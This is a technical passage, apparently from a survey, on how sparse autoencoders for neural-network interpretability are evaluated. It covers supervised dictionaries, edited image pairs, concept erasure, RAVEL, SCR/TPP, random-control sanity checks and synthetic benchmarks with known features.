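A probe's task is easier than an SAE's because a probe needs only one good direction for one concept, while an SAE needs directions that together reconstruct the activations. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) therefore uses labels to build a whole dictionary as a reference for SAEs.

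Their task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park, and Ben gave a ball to", where the language model GPT-2 Small should predict "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. A supervised dictionary has a vector for every value of every attribute, and its reconstruction of an activation vector is

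x̂ = x̄ + u(name to predict) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. The labels determine which vectors to add, so the only thing to learn is the vectors themselves.

When the same idea is applied to the 100 images with the labels "animal" and "dog", the vectors that reconstruct the activations with the least error are exactly a and d, the directions in dictionary 1. Fitting both vectors together keeps d out of the "animal" vector, whereas using the difference between the groups' averages would mix some of it in, as in the TCAV example.

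Makelov and colleagues first checked that their supervised dictionaries were a good enough reference. GPT-2 Small could still do the task when they replaced its activations with the dictionaries' reconstructions, and they could control its answers by changing a few vectors. They then ran the same tests on SAEs. The SAEs had latents that matched the attributes, as measured by F1, but gave less control over the model's answers than the supervised dictionaries. SAEs trained on sentences from the task needed fewer changes to edit an attribute than SAEs trained on general text, but both fell short of the reference.

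The comparison also revealed two ways SAEs failed. In "feature occlusion", an SAE learned the attribute with the larger effect on the activations and missed another that mattered to the task, even when the two effects were similar in size. In "feature over-splitting", an SAE divided an attribute with only two values among many latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced both failures in small artificial models, so they may not be specific to this task.

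Supervised dictionaries are hard to build for most tasks, because the attributes have to cover everything in the activations that the task depends on. Comparing an SAE with a supervised dictionary may also be unfair if the SAE describes the same information with different but useful concepts. Makelov and colleagues tried to allow for this in their editing test by using whichever latents worked best for each sentence, regardless of what those latents meant.

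### When losing to a supervised probe matters

Some researchers conclude from results like these that the latents don't represent the concepts. The neutrino network seems to support this conclusion, because a linear probe could predict the error in the network's direction estimate but no latent met the criteria for representing it. A main candidate latent needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 and had to keep predicting the property after matching. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then tested the main candidates on new events without retuning. A latent could predict the error fairly well and still fail the matching test, so these results don't show how much worse the latents were than the probe.

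Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues reply that a probe should do better, since it learns from the labels and can combine all 256 activations. Peng and colleagues add that an SAE probe has less information to use, because a reconstruction loses some of what the original activations contain. This argument is incomplete, because a linear probe's accuracy also depends on how easy the information is to read. An SAE's encoder is non-linear, so its latents could make a concept easier to read, particularly when superposition hides it from a linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for an advantage of this general kind and did not find one.

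The stronger defence of SAEs is that their latents serve a different purpose. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found that the direction estimate barely used their latents for event quality and brightness, they trained a second output to predict the estimate's error. Among the 20% of events with the lowest predicted error, the median error was 3.2 degrees, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. They then altered latents and found that the new output relied on a latent for bright, clean events. The SAE had no latent for the error itself, but its latents led the researchers to a useful predictor of it and helped explain how that predictor worked.

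Discovery was less successful elsewhere in the same study. The activity of 61 latents varied with an event's horizontal direction, and the activity of 207 rose or fell steadily with its angle from the vertical, but none of these latents passed the full validation. An SAE can produce many candidate concepts, but most of the work of confirming them may remain.

A loss to a supervised probe clearly counts against SAE latents if a correct dictionary would not have lost. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the network's true features might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probing. To check, one can run the latents, the true features and a supervised probe through the same test. If the true features also lose to the probe, the latents' loss is only weak evidence about the SAE.

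Synthetic activations make much of this test possible. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe for each of the 4,096 most common features in their synthetic data. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE design. Because they had built every feature as a direction, neither bad labels nor a missing concept can explain the gap, and they conclude that it reflects a limitation of current SAEs. Experiments by Barin-Pacela and colleagues support this conclusion, since sparse coding with the true directions beat a linear probe on new combinations of concepts. These tests can't be repeated on a real language model because its true features are unknown. Supervised dictionaries are the closest substitute, and SAEs also fell short in comparisons with them.

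Whether latents are good for discovery still needs its own test. Researchers could hide the labels of a large annotated dataset, have people or a language model name concepts from the latents alone, and count how many of the hidden concepts they recover. Other ways of proposing concepts, such as asking a language model to read the texts, would serve as baselines. If the SAEs with the best sparse-probing scores also recovered the most hidden concepts, a poor probing score would be evidence against using an SAE for discovery too. If probing scores were unrelated to the number of concepts recovered, Peng and colleagues would be right to treat detection and discovery as separate uses.

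## Changing one concept at a time

A latent that responds to street scenes can match the label "umbrella" fairly well because umbrellas often appear in them, and a probe for umbrellas can rely on street scenes for the same reason. To find out what a unit tracks, researchers can change one concept at a time instead of relying on the combinations in a dataset. They can edit the input, for example by removing the umbrella from a photograph, to test what the unit responds to. They can also edit the representation, for example by setting a latent to zero, to test what the network uses. The two tests can give different results. If a bird classifier has a neuron for striped bellies with no outgoing weights, removing the stripes from a photograph will silence the neuron, but setting the neuron to zero won't change the classifier's output.

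Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses some requests to show how much changing a representation can prove. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often the model refuses, then those activations influence refusal on the tested prompts. But this doesn't show that they are the model's only mechanism for refusing, or that the same change would work on new kinds of prompts.

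### Pairs of images with one difference

Klotz and colleagues built two collections of image pairs to test the latents that their matching procedure had assigned to each concept. In synCUB, each pair shows the same bird before and after a change to one attribute, such as a solid breast becoming spotted. To make each pair, they gave the image editor Flux2 a base photograph and a reference photograph with the desired attribute, and instructed it to change only that attribute and keep the bird's identity, pose and background.

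In synCOCO, the editor removes every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. Klotz and colleagues did not add objects, because the results would often look unrealistic. They chose to remove the kind with the fewest instances in the scene or, if there was a tie, the one that covered the largest area.

They then trained classifiers on the original photographs and flagged any pair in which a classifier misclassified the edited concept in either image. Four of the paper's authors reviewed pairs by eye.

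| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | One bird attribute changed | One kind of object removed |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Pairs flagged by the classifier | 54% | 72% |
| Human review | Flagged pairs only | Every pair kept |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |

The classifier alone was not a sufficient check. Of the 2,504 synCOCO pairs that passed it, the reviewers rejected 36%, mostly because part of the object was still there. In synCUB, nobody had reviewed the pairs that passed, so the reviewers checked 150 of these unflagged pairs mixed with 150 flagged ones, without knowing which were which. They rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, and Klotz and colleagues put the remaining error in synCUB at roughly 10%. It may be higher, because the reviewers also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs in this check, while the original review had removed only about 8% of them.

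### TAPAScore

The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond to an edit in the right direction. A group of latents counts as on (1) if any of its members fires and off (0) otherwise. For each pair, δ_add is the state of the group matched to the added attribute after the edit, minus its state before. δ_rem is the same difference for the group matched to the removed attribute. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the averages over all pairs, then

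TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Suppose an editor changes ten birds' bellies from solid to striped. The group for "striped belly" turns on in seven pairs, turns off in one and doesn't change in two, so Δ_add is 0.6. The group for "solid belly" turns off in five pairs and doesn't change in the others, so Δ_rem is −0.5. The TAPAScore is 1.1 out of a possible 2. The edits in synCOCO only remove objects, so Klotz and colleagues set Δ_add to zero there, and the highest possible score is 1. Scores on the two collections therefore can't be compared directly.

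In the example of 100 images, suppose an editor removes the animal from each of the 60 animal images. Dictionary 1's "animal" latent turns off every time, so it scores 1. Dictionary 2's best single match for "animal" is its dog latent, which turns off in only 40 of the 60 pairs, so it scores 0.67. If the researcher matches "animal" to both of dictionary 2's latents, the score is 1.

Replacing each dog with a cat should leave "animal" unchanged. Dictionary 1's "animal" latent stays on, while dictionary 2's single match turns off in all 40 pairs. Dictionary 2's group of two stays on, but only because one latent turns on as the other turns off. TAPAScore excludes concepts that the edit was not meant to change, so Klotz and colleagues separately report Δstay, the average absolute change in the groups matched to those concepts. It was 0.12 on synCOCO and 0.21 on synCUB.

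Klotz and colleagues consider these values low and conclude that unselective drift can't explain the high TAPAScores. The conclusion is reasonable, partly because TAPAScore counts changes with their sign, so random changes tend to cancel out. But a Δstay of 0.21 doesn't suggest that the latents are very selective. If it covers all 312 bird attributes, changing one attribute switched the groups for about 65 others.

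### Better matches can respond less

TAPAScore was near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations on both collections, so it passes the same basic control as the matching scores. For trained SAEs, TAPAScore sometimes disagreed with matching. On CUB, TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's image vectors matched the labels better as their dictionaries grew to 2,048 latents, but their TAPAScore peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. Choosing a dictionary by matching alone would have meant choosing one whose latents responded poorly when the attributes changed.

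One possible reason is that a larger dictionary has room for latents that detect particular species. These latents would match the attributes typical of their species, but they would stay active after an edit that changed an attribute and left the bird otherwise recognisable. Testing this would require comparing the latents with species labels.

By contrast, on synCUB the TAPAScores of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs closely followed their matching scores, and JumpReLU's stayed fairly stable when it matched groups of latents. On synCOCO, three of the four designs responded less well at the largest sizes, even though matching had stayed steady or improved. Matryoshka SAEs kept improving up to 2,048 latents, but their scores were lower overall.

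Klotz and colleagues also correlated the two scores across all designs and sizes. The correlation was positive on synCUB, and highest for groups chosen by F₀.₅. On synCOCO, it was near zero for groups and negative for single latents, so a better match with the object labels did not predict a better response to removing the object.

They recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depends on the network. With DINOv2 instead of CLIP, the decline in larger dictionaries was generally milder, and Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on synCUB at the largest sizes. With 1,024 latents, allowing 16 or 32 to be active gave the best compromise between matching and response, and allowing 64 or 128 generally made matching worse.

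### Whether an edit changes only one thing

Some concepts can't change alone. A bird's belly is part of its underparts, so turning a yellow belly white also changes the colour of the underparts. A latent for yellow underparts should respond, but Δstay would count its response as drift if that attribute were labelled as unchanged. Some of the 0.21 on synCUB may therefore come from latents that worked correctly.

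An image editor may also alter texture, lighting or background in ways that a reviewer would miss but that affect a vision network. The classifiers that Klotz and colleagues trained did worse on the synthetic images, with F1 falling from 0.63 to 0.42 for objects and from 0.58 to 0.42 for bird attributes. They attribute the drop to the controlled edits making the images unlike the originals, although faulty edits may also have contributed. A useful control would be to have the editor redraw each image without changing any concept and then count how many latents turn on or off.

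A weak response is also ambiguous, because the edit may have had little effect on the network's image vector. Klotz and colleagues therefore tested supervised linear probes the same way. If the probe for an attribute responds to an edit and the matched latents do not, the vector contains the change but the latents do not capture it.

Even with a perfect edit, a latent's response doesn't show whether the network uses that latent. Researchers have to change the representation to find out.

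### Erasing a concept

If a concept has the direction v, with length 1, a researcher can remove it from an activation vector x by computing

x′ = x − (v·x)v

The new vector has no component along v, so a probe in that direction can't detect the concept. If the network then performs worse, that is some evidence that it was using the concept.

An early use of this idea came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and erased grammatical properties from its activations as follows:

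1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until no probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the commonest label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.

Any large change to the activations might hurt BERT's performance, so they also tested removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the last layer when the words were not hidden. BERT's accuracy without any erasure was about 94%.

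| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing the start of phrases lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, so BERT may use the information slightly in that setting. The result for grammatical relations shows little, because erasing them removed 738 of the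 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing almost any 738 would destroy most of the information.

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure across six properties. Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated in general.

Erasing one concept may also erase another. Suppose a network's "dog" score for the 100 images depends only on the direction d, and a researcher wants to know whether the network uses "animal". The researcher removes the direction a, which the first probe found. A second probe can still use d to label only the dogs as animals. This is right on 80 images, whereas always answering "animal" would be right on 60, so the procedure removes d as well. The dog score disappears, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network relied on "animal".

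Elazar and colleagues tested for such mistakes by giving the erased labels back to the network and retraining its output layer. In the dog example, the label "animal" would not be enough to tell dogs from cats, so performance would not recover, which would reveal the mistake. In BERT, returning the labels restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech and named entities. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the erasure had probably removed other information too.

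### RAVEL: replacing one attribute

A more specific test is to replace a concept's value and check whether the output changes accordingly. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a dataset for this purpose from cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. To test whether a feature represents a city's continent, a researcher does the following:

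1. Run the language model on "Paris is in the continent of", which it should complete with "Europe".
2. Run it on a sentence about Tokyo and record the feature's value.
3. Run the Paris prompt again with the feature set to its Tokyo value, and check whether the answer becomes "Asia".
4. Make the same replacement in prompts about other attributes, such as "People in Paris speak", and check that the answers stay the same.

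The Cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second city's value. The Isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays correct for the first city, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is

Disentangle = (Cause + Isolation)/2

For example, if the continent changes in 80% of cases, while the language stays the same in 90% and the time zone in 50%, then Cause is 0.8, Isolation is 0.7 and the overall score is 0.75. Doing nothing would score about 0.5, because it preserves every attribute but changes none. Replacing everything the model represents about the city would also score about 0.5, so an SAE has to score clearly above 0.5.

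A perfect score may be impossible even for a good method. Since a city's country determines its continent, a model may be unable to represent Paris as in Japan but still in Europe. Huang and colleagues accept this possibility and treat a failure to separate two attributes as information about how the model organises its knowledge.

Karvonen and colleagues adapted RAVEL for SAEBench. They encode the last token of each of two names with the SAE, copy selected latents from one to the other, and put the decoded result back into the model. They select the latents with a mask trained on labelled examples to raise both Cause and Isolation. A supervised method that could also learn its own directions scored 0.87, which gives a rough idea of what is achievable.

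### SCR and TPP: deleting groups of latents

Changing a few latents may be enough to alter a model's answer even if the concept is spread over many more. Karvonen and colleagues therefore argue that setting latents to zero is a stricter test, because it removes a concept completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) both work this way. They come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. SCR automates an earlier method, SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents that influence a classifier and deletes the irrelevant ones. With a collection of short biographies, SCR works as follows:

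1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns to rely partly on gender.
2. Train a separate probe for gender, and rank the SAE's latents by their contribution to it.
3. Set the top latents to zero. SAEBench's main results use 20.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

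A latent's contribution is (dᵢ·P)(mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it), where dᵢ is the latent's direction and P is the probe's weight vector. The final score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. If these are 0.70, 0.82 and 0.95, the deletion has closed 48% of the gap.

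SCR needs a dataset with two sets of labels that can be made to coincide. TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes, such as news topics:

1. Train a probe for each class j and record its accuracy, Aⱼ.
2. For each class i, find the latents that contribute most to its probe and set them to zero.
3. Measure the accuracy of every probe after each deletion, Aᵢⱼ.
4. Subtract the average loss of accuracy on the other classes from the average loss on the targeted class.

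TPP = mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i = j, minus mean of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) for i ≠ j

If deleting a topic's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 30 points on average and the other probes' accuracy by 2, TPP is 0.28. (The published formulas subtract in the opposite order, which would give a good SAE a negative score, although the accompanying text treats higher scores as better.)

SCR and TPP change the representation and measure the effect on classifiers the researcher has trained, not on the language model's output. They therefore test whether a small group of latents contains most of the readable information about one concept and little about others, but not whether the model uses that information. Later tests have also cast doubt on how reliably either score ranks SAEs.

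### Good disentanglement scores and poor control

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025) tests whether latents that seem to represent separate concepts can also be used to control those concepts separately. Mueller and colleagues used sentences labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and subject area (news, science, fantasy or other). They made two concepts correlate by adding sentences that combined particular values, such as positive sentences about science. They trained SAEs at several levels of correlation, then tested them on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

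Because the SAEs had scored well on disentanglement, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing a latent would affect only its own concept. For each concept value, such as "science", they took the latent whose activity correlated most with it and set this latent to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the language model's final layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every concept value. They define

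Selectivity = |effect on the latent's own concept value| / sum of |effects on values of other concepts|

If the "science" latent changes the log-odds of science by 3 and those of the seven voice, tense and sentiment values by a total of 6, its selectivity is 0.5. A second measure, independence, divides a latent's effect on its own value by the sum of the effects that other concepts' latents have on that value. Neither measure has an upper limit.

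The table gives average selectivity at two levels of correlation. Shift SAEs learn from the differences between pairs of activation vectors.

| SAE design | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The latents usually had the intended effect, but average selectivity was below 1 for every design, so the side effects together were typically larger than the effect on the target. Average independence was also below 1. Some individual latents did much better, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Good disentanglement scores therefore did not predict independent control, even though the test sentences were simple and every label was known.

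Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered selectivity in only two of the six comparisons, and only slightly in one of those. Interactions between latents don't explain the side effects either, because each latent's direction affected several concepts on its own. When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98).

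The latent that best detects a concept in the input may not be the best one for controlling it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with latents chosen by their estimated influence on the final probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower. The study covers only four concepts and measures most effects with a probe rather than in the model's text, so the side effects could be larger or smaller in ordinary use.

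### Unusual activations and borrowed labels

Setting a latent to five times its normal maximum produces activations that the network has probably never processed. Some of the side effects may come from this rather than from how the network normally uses the latent. Smaller changes reduce this risk, but they may be too weak to reveal a real effect.

Even setting a latent to zero can produce an unnatural activation vector. If a researcher deletes dictionary 1's "animal" latent on a dog image, the vector a + d becomes d, which represents a dog that is not an animal. No image in the example produces that vector, so the response to it is weak evidence about how the network handles real images. Deleting dictionary 2's latent for dogs gives the zero vector, which does occur in the example, but this also removes "animal".

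Huang and colleagues copy values from a second input because most conceivable interventions would set a representation to values that no input produces. Copying ensures that the feature's new value is one it could really have, but the combination may still be unrealistic because the rest of the activation vector represents Paris.

All these tests also need labels to choose what to change and to score the result. If mislabelled data leads us to match "umbrella" to a latent that responds to streets, a perfect edit of the umbrella will show that this latent doesn't respond to umbrellas, but not whether another latent does.

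## Checking the measures themselves

A measure of interpretability can give a high score for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Researchers check for this by applying the measure to cases where they know roughly what the result should be, such as a random dictionary or one that contains exactly the right features.

### What a trustworthy measure must do

Chanin lists five properties that a good measure of SAE quality should have. Adding the usual comparison with a random control gives six requirements:

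- The score is higher for a trained representation than for a random one.
- The score rises with true quality wherever researchers can compute true quality.
- The score improves as an SAE trains.
- Repeating the measurement with a new random seed gives nearly the same score.
- Different SAEs get scores that differ by more than the measure's own fluctuations.
- The ranking of SAEs stays the same under settings that should be interchangeable.

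A measure should at least rate a trained representation better than a random control, but some measures failed to do so when Klotz and colleagues compared trained vision SAEs with untrained ones. The most informative requirement is that a measure track true quality, but researchers can test this directly only when the features are known.

The requirement about training is the most debatable. In the 100-image example, dictionary 2 has a lower training objective than dictionary 1, even though it has no "animal" latent. An SAE could therefore lose its "animal" latent as it trained, and a good measure would then fall. A decline during training is a warning sign, but it needs support from another test.

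### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built random controls by preventing part of an SAE from learning:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction keeps its random starting value, and the encoder learns when to use it.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random. The SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
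- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Korznikov and colleagues trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, using activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. If the usual measures detect learned features, the ordinary SAEs should score much higher. But the headline scores for the controls and the ordinary SAEs, in that order, were close: 0.87 and 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 and 0.72 on RAVEL, which tests whether editing latents can change one attribute without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

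The headline scores don't all come from the same control. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one latent | Probe on five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
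| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The headline result for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for RAVEL comes from the soft-frozen decoder. No single control comes close to the trained SAE in every column. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the frozen decoder achieved only about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over doing nothing. The frozen decoder's directions also carried some information about the data, because the researchers drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. With uniformly random directions, its accuracy with one latent was 0.67.

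The randomness of the soft-frozen decoder is also debatable. Suppose a latent starts with the random direction r, and a concept has the direction t, perpendicular to r. The latent may learn the direction 0.8r + 0.6t, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this latent can learn a lot about the concept.

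Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept direction has practically no chance of lying within the allowed distance of any starting direction. The soft-frozen decoder therefore can't reproduce the direction accurately, but it might still learn a useful approximation. When they raised the required similarity to 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, explained variance fell to 0.69 but the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. The decoder's freedom to learn therefore doesn't fully explain the control's high RAVEL score.

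They chose this control after noticing how little an SAE's directions move early in training. One JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, yet most of its directions were still close to their starting values. This suggests that SAEs may reconstruct activations well by making small adjustments to a large random dictionary.

The claim that the controls "match" trained SAEs also needs qualifying. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons for each measure, across two SAE designs, two layers of Gemma and one layer of Llama. The trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for probing with one latent and in 20 for RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. In the later Gemma layer and in Llama, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51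 to 0.53 on RAVEL, so the controls' similar scores there mainly show that no SAE did much better than an edit that does nothing.

### Shuffled decoders and random networks

Chanin tried two harsher controls on a public Gemma SAE with 16,384 latents. One was an SAE with random weights throughout, adjusted to have the same L0. The other kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the latents, so a latent that fires on French text might contribute the direction for sports.

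| Measure | Trained SAE | Shuffled decoder | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated explanation score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the directions barely changed the sparse probing and explanation scores, because both depend only on when latents fire. A researcher using only these two measures would not notice that every latent had the wrong direction. The other three measures change the activations through the decoder, and their scores collapsed. The drop for TPP is less convincing, because the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs.

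Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia-1B and on a version of it with random weights. The SAEs on the trained network generally scored significantly higher on SAEBench, except on TPP. Karvonen and colleagues advise caution about this comparison, because most of their metrics are meant for comparing SAEs on the same network. TPP, for example, measures changes in probe accuracy, and the probes on the random network were much less accurate to begin with.

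Randomising the network tests whether a score reflects what the network learned, while randomising the SAE tests whether it reflects what the SAE learned. If a measure passes the first test easily but the second only narrowly, much of a high score comes from the network's activations, and a mediocre SAE would also score fairly well.

A random control can also test a claim about one latent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies SAEs to a small network that forecasts the implied volatility of options on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Implied volatility is the amount of future price movement inferred from an option's price. The researchers knew in advance which concepts to look for, such as moneyness, which compares an option's exercise price with the fund's current price.

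The usual method is to look for latents that correlate with a concept, check that they recur across seeds, and change their values to see whether the forecast moves. This method found five families of concepts: moneyness, the fund's price, interest rates, and two descriptions of how implied volatility had recently varied across exercise prices. The researchers then compared the effect of changing these latents with the effect of changing random ones. The moneyness latents moved the forecast 4.49 times as much as random latents did, while those for the other four families moved it no more than random latents did.

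Probes on the latents could predict several of the concepts that failed, with an R² of 0.27 to 0.49 on new data. The latents contained information about these concepts, but there was no evidence that the network relied on the matched latents. The network could still use the concepts through many latents that each have a small effect. One pair of latents, for moneyness and one of the other concepts, had a larger joint effect than random pairs (p = 0.03). Five families form ten possible pairs, so this is weak evidence on its own.

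### Recovering features that are known

Random controls show whether a score is better than chance, but not whether it rises with true quality. To test that, researchers need activations built from known features.

Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some features far more common than others. They gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none, so the task was difficult but not impossible.

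The SAEs mostly recovered the most common features, which partly explains why reconstruction looked so good. The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 activation vectors to 1 in 300,000, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences. Recovering only 8% of the features therefore matters less for describing typical activations, but it is a serious failure if the goal is to find rare concepts, and explained variance does not reveal it.

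SynthSAEBench, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, is a larger and more realistic test. Of its 16,384 features, 10,880 form 128 trees, in which each general feature has four narrower ones that depend on it. Only one of the four can be active at a time, much as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. The features are also correlated, and most are rare, with about 34 active at once.

The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs trained on language models to have fewer latents than those models have features. They measure true quality with two scores. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between the directions of latents and features, paired one to one. The firing score is the average F1 between each latent's firings and those of its best-matching feature.

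In the example of 100 images, dictionary 1 gets 1 on both scores. Dictionary 2 gets a direction score of 0.85, because its latent for other animals has exactly the "animal" direction and its latent for dogs has a similarity of 0.71 with the "dog" direction. It gets a firing score of 0.75, because its latent for dogs has an F1 of 1, but its latent for other animals fires on only 20 of the 60 animals, for an F1 of 0.5.

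Matryoshka SAEs had the best direction and firing scores on SynthSAEBench, the two measures of true quality, but they reconstructed poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed best but scored low on both measures.

To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions in the activation vectors. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more, and every design except matching pursuit reconstructed the activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better, but its direction and firing scores fell. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits the overlaps. The dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, so part of a typical activation vector comes from features without a latent. Matching pursuit can approximate this part using other features' latents whose directions overlap with it. This improves the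 reconstruction but makes those latents fire on inputs that don't contain their features.

Results with known features can depend on how researchers train the SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran four SAE designs on SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their own synthetic test and a slightly different similarity score. Matryoshka scored lowest, at 0.31 with an L0 of 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had tuned some of their training methods for the benchmark, including Matryoshka's, which may explain why the ranking reversed.

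### Which scores follow true quality

Chanin's audit (May 2026) uses SynthSAEBench to test the measures instead of the SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven sparsity levels, and added a perfect dictionary made from the true features. He built synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. For example, a probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active. He could not test automated explanations, which need text, or RAVEL, which needs a language model.

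The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the direction score across the 35 trained SAEs. The setting is the number of latents a probe can use or the researcher deletes.

| Measure | Small setting | Medium setting | Large setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 or 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
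| SCR (10, 100 or 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well. It also did well on combinations of features, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87. Chanin included combinations because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. For instance, "the letter L" could cover separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter.

He also tested sparse probing on features too rare for the SAEs to be expected to learn. Scores on these features shouldn't correlate with SAE quality. The correlations were low, at 0.01 to 0.23, but they rose to about 0.7 in two variants of the synthetic data, one with more frequent features and one with more variable feature strengths. In these variants, a probe may detect a feature from other latents that tend to fire with it.

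The results also depend on the definition of true quality. With the firing score instead of the direction score, the correlations for single features were 0.31, 0.46 and −0.22. The firing score penalises a latent for also firing weakly on many wrong inputs, but a probe doesn't, because it can have its own threshold. Chanin counts a measure as successful if it tracks either score. This is reasonable for a first check, but it means a good sparse-probing score doesn't show that a latent fires at the right times.

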